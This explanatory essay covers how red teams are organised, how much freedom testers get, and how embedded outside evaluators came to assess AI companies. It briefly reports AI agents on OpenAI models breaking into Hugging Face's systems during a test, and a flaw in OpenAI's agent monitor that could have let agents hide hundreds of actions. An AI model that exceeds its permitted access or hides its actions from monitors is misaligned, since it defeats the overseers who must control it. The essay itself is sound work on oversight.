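# How human red teams are organised and how much freedom testers are given

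## What is a red team, and which decisions can be left to it?

A red team is a group of people whom an organisation authorises to attack its own systems, plans or sites to find their weaknesses. A bank may have one attack its payment systems, an army may have one play the enemy, and a company that builds AI models may have one try to provoke harmful answers before release. The name dates from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The term covered more than mock attacks early on. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, used a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should get an order for an experimental aircraft.

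### Who takes part in a test

The sponsor is the body that orders the test and has authority over whatever the red team attacks. This authority lets the sponsor permit the red team's acts, many of which would otherwise be crimes.

In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *red team* has two jobs. It emulates a potential adversary to show what a successful attack would do, and it shows what works for the defenders. The second job is easy to overlook, but it means that an attack the defenders catch on the first day is also a finding.

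Those defenders are the blue team. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* also uses the name for specialists who examine a customer's network with the customer's cooperation, often before any red team arrives. In writing about red teams, the name nearly always means the defenders.

In many tests the blue team does not know that a test is under way. Staff who expect an attack are more alert than on an ordinary working day, which changes the result, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the EU's rules for attack tests on financial firms. A few insiders must know, so that someone can tell the mock attack from a real one. They form the control team, which manages the risks of the test and can stop it. Many documents call this group the white team or white cell, which causes some confusion because NIST's *White Team* also uses the name for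 the referees who enforce the rules and score the sides in an exercise. The European Central Bank (ECB), which runs a framework for attack tests on financial firms, changed "White Team" to "Control Team" to match EU law.

The rules of engagement state in writing what testers may and may not do, whom they contact and when they stop. By the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, they are set before the test starts and also give the testers authority to carry out the listed activities without asking again. A short set of rules can therefore leave testers with less freedom than a long one, if they must ask permission for anything not listed.

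A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope, usually to list its weaknesses. The European Commission describes an ordinary penetration test as a detailed look at technical weaknesses, often in a single system, whereas a red team test simulates a full targeted attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology. NIST's *red team exercise* draws a similar distinction, with the organisation's mission or business processes as the target. But the terms overlap. NIST's *penetration testing* lists seven definitions, and in one of them testers chain weaknesses across several systems, much as a red team would. EU law calls its own red team tests "threat-led penetration testing". The label doesn't show how much freedom the testers have, so one has to look at who makes which decisions.

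### Six decisions in any test

Latitude is the set of decisions about a test that the sponsor leaves to the testers. A convenient inventory comes from NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008. Its template for rules of engagement has separate entries for, among other things, purpose, boundaries, schedule, equipment, permitted activities, halting and reports. They boil down to six decisions:

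- The objective is what the testers are to achieve or find out. "Reach the payroll database" is an objective. "Tell us what worries you" is barely one, and leaves most of the choosing to the testers.
- The scope is the systems, people and places that the testers may test. NIST calls it crucial to name the systems that are off limits, on what it terms the "exclude list".
- The method is how the testers go about it: the tools, the order of steps, the choice of attack. The template has room for the tools that the sponsor allows on its network and for whether testers may install or change files there.
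- Time and resources include the hours of testing, the equipment and the access that testers start with. Someone who begins with an administrator's password runs a different test from someone who begins with a public web address.
- Stopping covers both the end of the test and any interruption. NIST wants written criteria for halting, a plan for the case in which a real attacker turns up halfway through, and a procedure for starting again.
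- Reporting is what the testers write down, how often, and for whom. One sponsor may want a daily status report on confirmed break-ins, another a single report at the end with hunches included.

A sponsor can keep any of these decisions and leave the rest to the testers. In the EU's tests of financial firms, for instance, the firm selects the business functions to be attacked and the testers propose how to attack them. A software company might do the reverse, giving a tester one tool and asking for whatever turns up. Testing is called directed when the sponsor names the risk, target or steps in advance, and open-ended when the testers choose what to look for as well as how. These terms suit the extreme cases but are too coarse for the rest, because there are at least six separate decisions and most of them can be left partly to the testers.

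These decisions also partly depend on one another. NIST points out that sponsors often confine assessors to set timeframes, a limit that real attackers do not face. A tester who can choose any method but has only three days cannot choose an attack that starts with a month of befriending an employee, so a tight schedule also limits the choice of method. Testers' freedom can also change during a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* guidance for control teams (2025) makes these teams responsible for keeping the test within its scope and advising testers who want to depart from that scope.

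### A scale with five levels

One attempt to grade testers' freedom comes from software testing. Software testers distinguish scripted testing, in which a person follows written steps, from exploratory testing, in which the person designs, runs and interprets tests at the same time and uses each result to decide what to do next. *Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) argues that this division is too black and white and proposes five levels, including the two extremes. Each level has its own kind of test charter, a short written brief for a testing session, and each charter contains one more element than the one above it.

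At the freestyle level, the tester receives only the test object (the thing to test). High exploration adds one or more goals. Medium exploration adds restrictions, such as risks to concentrate on, priorities, tools or functions to cover. Low exploration adds steps, but the tester still picks the test data (the particular inputs). In fully scripted testing, the charter also specifies the data.

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that patients use to book, move and cancel appointments. The hospital has built a copy filled with invented patients and asks a tester to attack the copy. The five briefs might read as follows.

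| Level | The hospital's brief | What passes from the tester to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | "Here is a copy of our appointment chatbot. Test it." | The outer scope: the tester may attack this copy and nothing else |
| High exploration | Adds: "Find out whether it will give one patient's details to somebody else." | The objective |
| Medium exploration | Adds: "Look only at moving and cancelling appointments. Pose as a patient's relative. Use no automated tools. Treat the name of the clinic as the most sensitive detail." | More of the scope, part of the method, and the priorities |
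| Low exploration | Adds: "Open the chat without logging in. Ask to move a relative's appointment. Give a wrong date of birth. Ask which clinic the appointment is with. Note the answer." | The choice of attack and the order of steps |
| Fully scripted | Adds the invented patient's name, the wrong date of birth and the exact sentences to type | The wording and every other input |

The step from freestyle to high exploration may cost the tester more than any later one. A freestyle tester might discover that the chatbot books two patients into the same slot, recommends a dose of painkillers, or falls apart in Polish. Once the hospital has asked about privacy, none of that is the tester's business, even though the tester still picks every tool and types every sentence freely. (Whether the tester may mention the painkillers anyway depends on the reporting rules, about which the charter is silent.)

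The last step is often small for ordinary software, but it is larger for a chatbot. In the example from Ghazi and colleagues, the test data are the files that a tester copies onto a memory card. For a chatbot the data are the words, and a chatbot built on a language model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. A tester with a low-exploration brief therefore still controls a large part of the attack, while a tester with a script checks a single attack once.

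The scale therefore needs some care outside the field its inventors built it for. They evaluated it in focus groups with twenty people at four companies in Sweden (Axis Communications, Ericsson, Softhouse Consulting and Sony Mobile Communications). Practitioners generally credited the freer levels with finding more serious defects and the scripted ones with giving a clearer record of what had been tested. This is decent evidence that working testers can tell the levels apart and find them useful for writing charters, but the study did not measure what testers find at each level, and Ghazi and colleagues concede that the participants had not worked at all five. The evaluation also involved no blue team and no live service that a careless tester could bring down.

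A deeper problem is that the scale combines several decisions, especially at the medium level. Suppose two hospitals each give the tester a goal and one restriction. The first forbids automated tools, which limits the method but leaves the whole chatbot open to testing. The second confines the tester to the cancellation function, which limits what can be tested but leaves the method largely open. Both briefs count as medium. A hospital that forbids automated tools but states no goal has no place on the scale, because every level with restrictions also has a goal.

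The same thing happens in the example from the focus groups, where participants rewrote a test of a phone feature that lets a memory card serve as internal storage. The high-exploration charter gives only the aim of verifying the feature. The medium one asks the tester to try cards of different speed and size, move a card to another device and extract files from it. The low one lists five steps, from inserting the card to saving, but also adds a check against the written requirements and a top priority that no data be lost. The scale places priorities at the medium level. If testers with the low charter found fewer faults than those with the medium one, nobody could tell whether the steps, the new priority or the changed aim was responsible.

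The scale leaves out time, stopping and reporting. A hospital could give one tester the freestyle brief and one hour, and give another the privacy goal, three weeks, a login for the appointments database and permission to report anything odd. The first tester would rank as freer on the scale, even though many testers would prefer the second job.

### Attacking a defence and challenging a plan

Some red teams challenge a plan or a belief, unlike the hospital's tester, who attacks something that exists and can break. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one that subjects an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. Such a team uses structured critical-thinking exercises, some of which take several hours. The ministry calls a team that adopts an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell", and warns that people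 often confuse the two.

The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) uses "red team" and "red cell" interchangeably for the group that stands in for the adversary. It defines red teaming as simulating an adversary's decisions or behaviour in order to improve a defence. It lists challenging an organisation's thinking separately, under the NATO term "alternative analysis". The glossary and another reference work, published two years apart, use the same name for different jobs, so a reader who meets the term in a military document has to check which is meant.

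The two jobs also produce different kinds of evidence. A mock attack shows whether the tester got the patient's record, while a challenge to a plan produces an argument that the planners can accept or dismiss. The UK Ministry of Defence cites the Chilcot Inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, which found in 2016 that ministers had presented intelligence about weapons with unjustified certainty and that planning had been "wholly inadequate". The ministry sees a strong case that red teaming could have led to a sounder analysis. It may be right, but this can't be tested because no one can run the decision again.

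The team's freedom matters in both kinds of work, but it covers different decisions. A team that challenges a plan needs to know whether it may question the plan's aim or only the details, and who will read what it writes. It has little use for a list of forbidden tools or excluded computers. At the hospital, such a team might ask how the reception desk would cope if the chatbot failed on a Monday morning, or whether a chatbot should handle cancellations at all. A tester working from one of the five briefs has no reason to ask either question.

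## Where does a red team sit, and whom does it answer to?

Suppose a tester at the hospital concludes that the chatbot should not handle cancellations at all. If she reports to the manager who bought the chatbot, he may not pass her finding on, but he may have to respond to it if she reports to the hospital's board. The people above the testers decide what happens to a finding, and testers who know this may adjust what they look for.

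The hospital could staff its test in at least five ways. It could keep a permanent team, borrow employees from other jobs for a few days, or hire a firm. It could invite outside experts, such as a doctor, a privacy lawyer and a hacker, to each test what they know best. Or it could give outside evaluators a desk in the building and access close to that of its own staff, which AI companies call embedded evaluation. The table shows the usual division of power, though a charter or contract can change any entry.

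| Arrangement | Who picks the targets | Who sees the report | Who can hold it back | What the testers know of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent internal team | Senior management, or the team itself within a standing remit | The official above the team, and usually the people whose work it attacked | That official | A great deal, and more every year |
| Staff who test part-time | Their own manager, who may also own the product | The same manager and close colleagues | The same manager | How it was built, sometimes because they built it |
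| Hired firm | The client, by contract | The client | The client | Whatever the client discloses |
| Network of outside experts | The sponsor, who matches experts to risks | The sponsor | The sponsor, through confidentiality terms | Little about the system, much about their own subject |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Both sides, by negotiation | The sponsor in full, the public in part | The sponsor, for whatever it may redact | Much of what employees know, within agreed limits |

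### Top cover

The fullest official discussion of reporting lines is in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. The board used the term "red team" broadly, for mock adversaries as well as devil's advocates. Its chairman called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

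Several of the failures on the board's list occur when a red team is too close to the organisation it serves. The bureaucracy can capture the team, or the team can give up its own independence by trying to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. Other failures come from too much distance. A team far from the decisions becomes marginal, and one that hardly talks to the people whose work it attacks becomes "just another sideline critic". A team that leaks its findings loses the confidence of the people who were supposed to act on them. The board's members also remarked that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams themselves.

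The board's remedy is "top cover", meaning protection by somebody senior enough to make the organisation listen. Somebody with authority has to consider the team's findings in time to act on them, but doesn't have to accept them. In return, the team answers for the relevance, timing and confidentiality of its work.

The board's best example is a US Navy programme that looks for ways to find and threaten the Navy's own ballistic-missile submarines. The Navy set it up in the early 1970s, with the Soviet Union in mind, and it was still running when the board reported three decades later. Its testers had access to the details of the submarine programme, stable funding and the independence to criticise. They answered directly to a senior official outside the submarine programme's chain of management who could order corrections. The board also lists the programme among the red teams that need not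 imitate a particular adversary and may look for any technology that could defeat the system.

On this account, testers can know a system in detail without answering to the people who run it. But the board names no weakness that the programme found or the Navy fixed, so the only support for this claim is the board's judgement and the Navy's continued funding. The US Air Force's own red team used a more concrete measure of success, the number of times its data had changed a development plan or a purchase, for example by limiting a first production run until a better version was ready.

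Top cover also carries a risk, because a patron powerful enough to protect a red team from the people it criticises can also choose whom it criticises. The UK Ministry of Defence expects the sponsor to set the "exam question", authorise the work and act on the findings. It also warns that an unscrupulous user may employ a red team selectively for "hatchet jobs".

### Doing without a separate team

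The ministry has partly moved away from separate red teams because they take time to set up, use scarce staff and may be too slow to keep up with events. Its earlier guide, last issued in 2013, covered independent red teams as an aid to decisions. The 2021 handbook centres on a "red team mindset", in which ordinary staff routinely apply quick critical-thinking techniques to their own problems.

One such technique is devil's advocacy, in which somebody argues that a finished plan will fail and explains why. The ministry concedes that arguing against one's own plan takes "some tricky mental gymnastics", and prefers to give the role to a colleague who had little part in writing the plan, and to rotate it. It also warns that if the team treats the exercise as a formality, everybody comes away more confident in a bad plan because it seems to have survived a test.

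This comes close to the part-time arrangement in the table. The main weakness of that arrangement, described by the Defense Science Board, is that an engineer on a temporary red team has trouble challenging the chief engineer, who is two levels above him and for whom he has worked and will work again. A mindset doesn't help much with that. For complex problems, the ministry itself still thinks a separate team works best, ideally with six people, some of them subject experts and some intelligent outsiders.

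The ministry would form that team for a single project, whereas the US Navy kept a standing one. People assembled for one project have no stake in the plan and bring what the ministry calls fresh perspectives, but they start out knowing little about the subject, and critics can call them unqualified. The Navy's submarine testers had decades to learn their subject, but they could also grow comfortable in that time. The Navy guarded against this with the independent reporting line, which a project team would need just as much.

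### How much the testers should know

The US missile defence programme tried several arrangements for where its red teams sat and whom they answered to. By 2003 the Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors had used red teams for almost two decades, and the Defense Science Board reviewed those teams together.

Some of these teams imagined the decoys and other devices an enemy might use to get a missile past the defences. They had little contact with the designers, and their work tended to have little effect. The programme tested its designs against these devices, but designed for the threats in intelligence reports. Other teams looked for weaknesses in the actual system, which required a continuous and detailed exchange with its designers. The board had the impression that this kind of work had been hard to achieve and sustain "in spite of good intentions". The agency's director eventually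 used a high-profile white team to get the red teams and designers to talk.

One long-running team was deliberately given no classified information about the defences it was trying to beat. In 1992 an earlier task force of the board had worried that the missile defence programme was neglecting simple countermeasures. The programme's managers responded by giving a countermeasure problem to about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees. They designed countermeasures, and often built them, with commercial software, standard machine tools and shop-bought electronics. Several worked well enough to be shown in flight tests. A new group took over for each of more than a dozen missions. However, the board could not tell whether the teams' work had much impact on the programme.

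The case for using testers who don't know the system is strong here, because the test was meant to show what an adversary of modest means could do without inside help. An expert who knows the system can't show that by pretending not to know it. The owner will also find it harder to dismiss a successful attack from outside, since he can't say that the testers had the plans. But these testers could not know whether the part of the system their device defeated was important, and they were not included in discussions where someone might have told them.

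Another outside group, a commission on the threat from ballistic missiles, fared better. The US Congress created it in the 1990s, and the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld chaired it. It examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The board thought the commission had perhaps affected the management of missile defence more than any other external red team. Rumsfeld was defence secretary again by the time the board wrote, and its recommendations were addressed to him, which is a reason to discount its praise slightly. The commission had full information and a mandate from outside the department. The young engineers had neither, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from what each group knew and how much from who had sent it.

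These few cases come secondhand from an advisory body, which gives no measure of what each team found. They suggest that independence and inside knowledge conflict less than they appear to. The Navy's testers and the commission both had a good deal of each because someone with power over the target had granted it. Where no one had, designers had little reason to share what they knew with people whose job was to find flaws in their work.

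### Testers inside AI companies in China

Official handbooks describe how a red team should fit into an organisation. To learn how red teams fit in practice, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*. The interviewees attack generative AI models (systems that produce text, images or other content) or do closely related work. Eight were employees of companies or institutes who tested full-time or alongside an engineering job, five were university researchers, and two were testers from outsourcing firms. The other two were a product manager with red-team duties and an outside expert on risk.

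In several of these organisations, the same people handled both attack and defence. One tester said he spent his working day reading up on new threats, planning and running mock attacks, analysing the results and sending suggested improvements to other departments. An engineer on a fashion app said her team divided up the areas to attack each day, then worked out where and how to fix what broke. Ren and colleagues attributed this overlap to constant change in generative AI and to limited resources.

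Suggesting a repair doesn't threaten a tester's independence much, and a red team is supposed to help the defenders anyway. Familiarity may be a bigger problem. One of the university researchers said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults in the training, walk into the defenders' traps and become less creative. The Navy's example suggests that inside knowledge doesn't always have this effect. The difference may be that the submarine testers did not spend their days with the people who built the submarines.

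Other testers had little say over what to look for. At a major social media platform whose AI writes comments under users' posts, four colleagues each received part of a keyword list. They discussed only the assigned words, and one of them said the group had no broader goal to discuss. The risk expert, whom a government project had invited in, received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. He wrote prompts to see whether the model would reproduce these terms. He could word the prompts as he liked, but a dangerous answer that contained none of the listed terms fell outside his task.

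His manager also restricted the method. Testers were to use their imaginations and leave out any attack already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed it. This left testers free to invent attacks, but it meant that nobody checked whether the documented ones had been fixed.

Much of the study concerns resistance from management. A tester from an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team should win to save trouble later. Another described an attack on weather-prediction software in which his team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI and generated false disaster warnings. Leaders at first thought the warnings, which the testers had made entertaining, might be useful for social media promotion. When it became clear that the flaw was in the system's architecture and that the defenders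 could not fix it, the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

Late testing makes such reactions more likely. Eleven interviewees said red teaming came after the software had been built, and four said it came just before release, when a basic flaw costs the most to fix. Officials at the US military's Joint Forces Command had made a similar complaint to the Defense Science Board two decades earlier. They wanted red teams to start work before people had invested large sums of money, their egos and their careers in an idea.

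The testers also had little seniority, which made it hard to resist. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers described repeated exposure to disturbing material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said that men had left or moved after working on AI-generated pornography, and that managers had gradually given the work to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. An e-commerce engineer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant. Two researchers said that red teamers in universities, by contrast, often reported their findings directly to regulators, outside the control of any product director.

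The interviews by Ren and colleagues are good evidence that these pressures exist and of how they work from day to day, but they can't show how common the pressures are, in China or anywhere else. The researchers recruited through social networks and then asked participants to suggest others, which tends to reach people who know one another. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Only two were women, and the account of how the pornography work changed hands comes mainly from one of them. Some of the counts refer to 15 people rather than 17. The stories about angry leaders come from the testers alone, and the study did not compare what different teams found or missed. The lists of sensitive words compiled by government agencies may also reflect Chinese regulation more than red teaming elsewhere.

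### Outsiders at the door

The large American developers have their own red teams. By 2024 Microsoft had a director for its AI red team, and OpenAI had a red-teaming lead. Both spoke at a workshop that October, which Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) summarises. In the keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She wanted independent evaluators with legal protection.

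Governments had begun to supply some outside testers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its British counterpart had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute. A public institute answers to someone outside the company, but these institutes still gained access by agreement with the companies.

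Access shortly before release also comes too late, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo points out that a developer may use a model internally long before the public sees it, and that some of the worst accidents could happen then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test those by questioning the finished product. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but an incident in July 2026 supports its argument. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fault arose during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

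OpenAI let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, to investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two days grew to six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. The Defense Science Board had worried about red teams that tried to guess what the sponsor wanted. In this case, two competent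 groups that did not answer to OpenAI reported a milder pressure of the same kind, because they wanted outsiders to be invited again.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies and several others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

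### What the evaluators got

The negotiations that followed were mostly about who controls the report. According to two people Reuters did not name, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October because they feared evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers signed a letter from the evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

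Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. The evaluators had asked in their letter that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess. However good Faculty's testers may be, this arrangement is more like the hired firm in the table than the Navy's programme.

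On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. The next table compares the terms for two of them with those of an earlier trial at OpenAI by METR and Redwood, which was separate from their Hugging Face investigation. The details come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

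| Evaluator | People and time | What they may examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo | Six people, four months | Selected models (some unreleased), training data, records of flagged behaviour and of interventions | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |
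| Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models (at least one internal), their raw written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Its own report, after any redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

METR is to run two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

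The summer trial is the best evidence so far that inside access helps testers find vulnerabilities. CNA reports that METR and Redwood discovered several new ones in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. A tester with access only to the finished model probably could not have found that one. OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

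Critics still hold that the November terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. The article discloses that the magazine's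 parent company is suing OpenAI. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so there is little left to dispute about the level of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes a voluntary programme with credible partners but says plainly that it does not keep the promise, which seems about right.

The limits on conversation matter because employees often know where the problems are. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public record doesn't settle it. But one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator working inside the company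 learns less if employees keep quiet.

OpenAI has good reason to set conditions on access, because an evaluator who sees source code and unreleased models could do real damage through carelessness or by taking a job with a competitor. But trade secrets and evidence of danger are often the same material. This is clearest in Transluce's terms. It will examine at least one model that nobody outside OpenAI can use, but it is not allowed to publish its results on that model. The public therefore gets the least from this part of the work, even though it is where embedding is most needed.

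The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access to the committee. If the committee uses its position, it will be the closest equivalent in these agreements to the Navy's senior official outside the programme. Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI, has also undertaken to report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This modest term may be the most useful one for people outside the committee.

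## Why fix the goal and leave the method to the testers?

Sponsors often give testers an objective and let them choose the method. Under the hospital's high-exploration brief, testers try to find out whether the chatbot will give one patient's details to somebody else, and they decide how to go about it.

The main argument for leaving the method to testers is that they learn things during a test that the sponsor could not have known when it wrote the brief. Suppose a hospital's chatbot refuses to say when a patient's appointment is, but a tester notices that it answers differently depending on whether the appointment she asks to move exists. Her obvious next step is to guess times until the answer shows that she has found the real one. The hospital could not have scripted that step, because if it had known about the flaw, it would have fixed it. The argument is weaker when the sponsor already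 knows what to test. If the hospital wants to know whether last month's repair still works, a script is enough.

Real attackers also don't follow a script, and when one method fails they try another. A test with fixed steps shows only how the defences cope with those steps. But testers who choose their own methods don't automatically behave like attackers, since they have their own habits, work under a contract and don't fear arrest. A sponsor worried about a particular gang may have to ask the testers to imitate it, which restricts their choice of methods.

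Another argument is that people work harder on their own plans. This is plausible, and economists have derived a version of it, but greater motivation doesn't necessarily mean that testers find more problems. Researchers have tested directly whether testers with more freedom do.

### Mission command

Armies faced this problem long before software companies did. Mission command is the doctrine that orders should state the purpose and leave the means to subordinates. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The reformers realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Under *Auftragstaktik*, German for roughly "mission tactics", a commander gave subordinates a clear goal, resources and a time frame, and they planned the rest. They had to act on what they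 saw, even if that meant departing from earlier orders.

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. He also thought that a commander who keeps intervening destroys other people's effectiveness by taking over their work, and ends up with more than he can handle. By 1905, under the American field regulations, officers were to stress the object of an order and "leave open the means to be employed".

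For example, in April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant asked William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as much as he could. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but wanted to see it as early as possible. Sherman wrote back six days later, setting out specific operations. He promised not to let side issues distract him, and to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else. Grant could tell from this that Sherman had understood the goal. A sponsor can get the same reassurance by asking testers for a page on how they mean to begin.

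Modern orders of this kind include a short statement of the commander's intent, which gives the purpose of the operation and the situation the commander wants at the end. The purpose matters most when the plan stops making sense. The hospital might likewise tell its testers that it fears a violent former partner could find out where a patient is being treated. They would then see why the name of a clinic matters more than an insurance number, and would still be free to choose their methods.

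The amount of freedom the doctrine recommends depends on the situation. The U.S. Army tells commanders to weigh the risk, their troops' training, the level of trust and any legal or ethical ambiguity. In a helicopter assault, the flight and landing need precise timing and tight control, while the movement on the ground afterwards needs less. A hospital could likewise supervise testers during the one hour when they work with live patient records and leave them alone for the rest of the week. The hospital would still be responsible for the result, just as commanders remain responsible when they delegate authority.

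Mission command also depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the job, which soldiers build through years of training together. A firm hired for three weeks shares little of this with its client. Even armies find mission command difficult. Before the 2019 edition appeared, General Townsend conceded in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had left junior leaders little chance to lead. A sponsor who promises testers free choice of methods but then wants to approve every step can expect a similar reaction.

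### What a tester's own taste costs the sponsor

Mission command assumes that subordinates broadly want what their commander wants. Economists have studied what happens when they don't. In the classic model, which Bengt Holmström set out in 1977, a principal has the authority to decide, and an agent knows more but has somewhat different preferences. Holmström treats the same problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*. As Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias*, the principal must give the agent discretion to benefit from what the agent knows, but the agent will use some of that discretion for himself.

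In this illustration, the sponsor is the principal and the tester is the agent. The model was not built for red teams, and the numbers below do not come from any real test.

In a simple model, every possible attack lies on a line from 0 to 1, with the dullest checks at 0 and the most spectacular break-ins at 1. One point, *x*, is the attack that would serve the sponsor best. The tester knows *x*, but the sponsor knows only that every point is equally likely. The tester would rather carry out the attack at *x* + *b*, where *b* is his taste for showy findings. (If he prefers easy findings instead, the line can run from the most laborious attacks to the easiest, and the calculations stay the same.) The sponsor's loss is the square of the distance between *x* and the attack the tester carries out, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

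If the sponsor decides without the tester, the best choice is the middle of the line, and the average loss is 1/12. If the sponsor leaves everything to the tester, the attack is always off by *b*, so the loss is *b*². Full delegation is therefore better when *b* is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.289.

The sponsor can do better than either by allowing everything up to a limit. In this model the best limit is 1 − *b*, which is 0.8 when *b* = 0.2. When *x* is below 0.6, the tester does as he likes, and his choice is 0.2 too high. When *x* is above 0.6, he wants to go past the limit but has to stop at 0.8. Those values of *x* are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, so their midpoint, 0.8, is the best single guess the sponsor could make for them.

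The loss is 0.04 in the 60 per cent of cases where the limit doesn't matter, and about 0.013 on average in the other 40 per cent. Together that gives about 0.029. For any *b* up to 0.5 the same steps give

(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Tester's bias *b* | Limit at 1 − *b* | How often the limit binds | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the limit | Loss if the sponsor decides alone |
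|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

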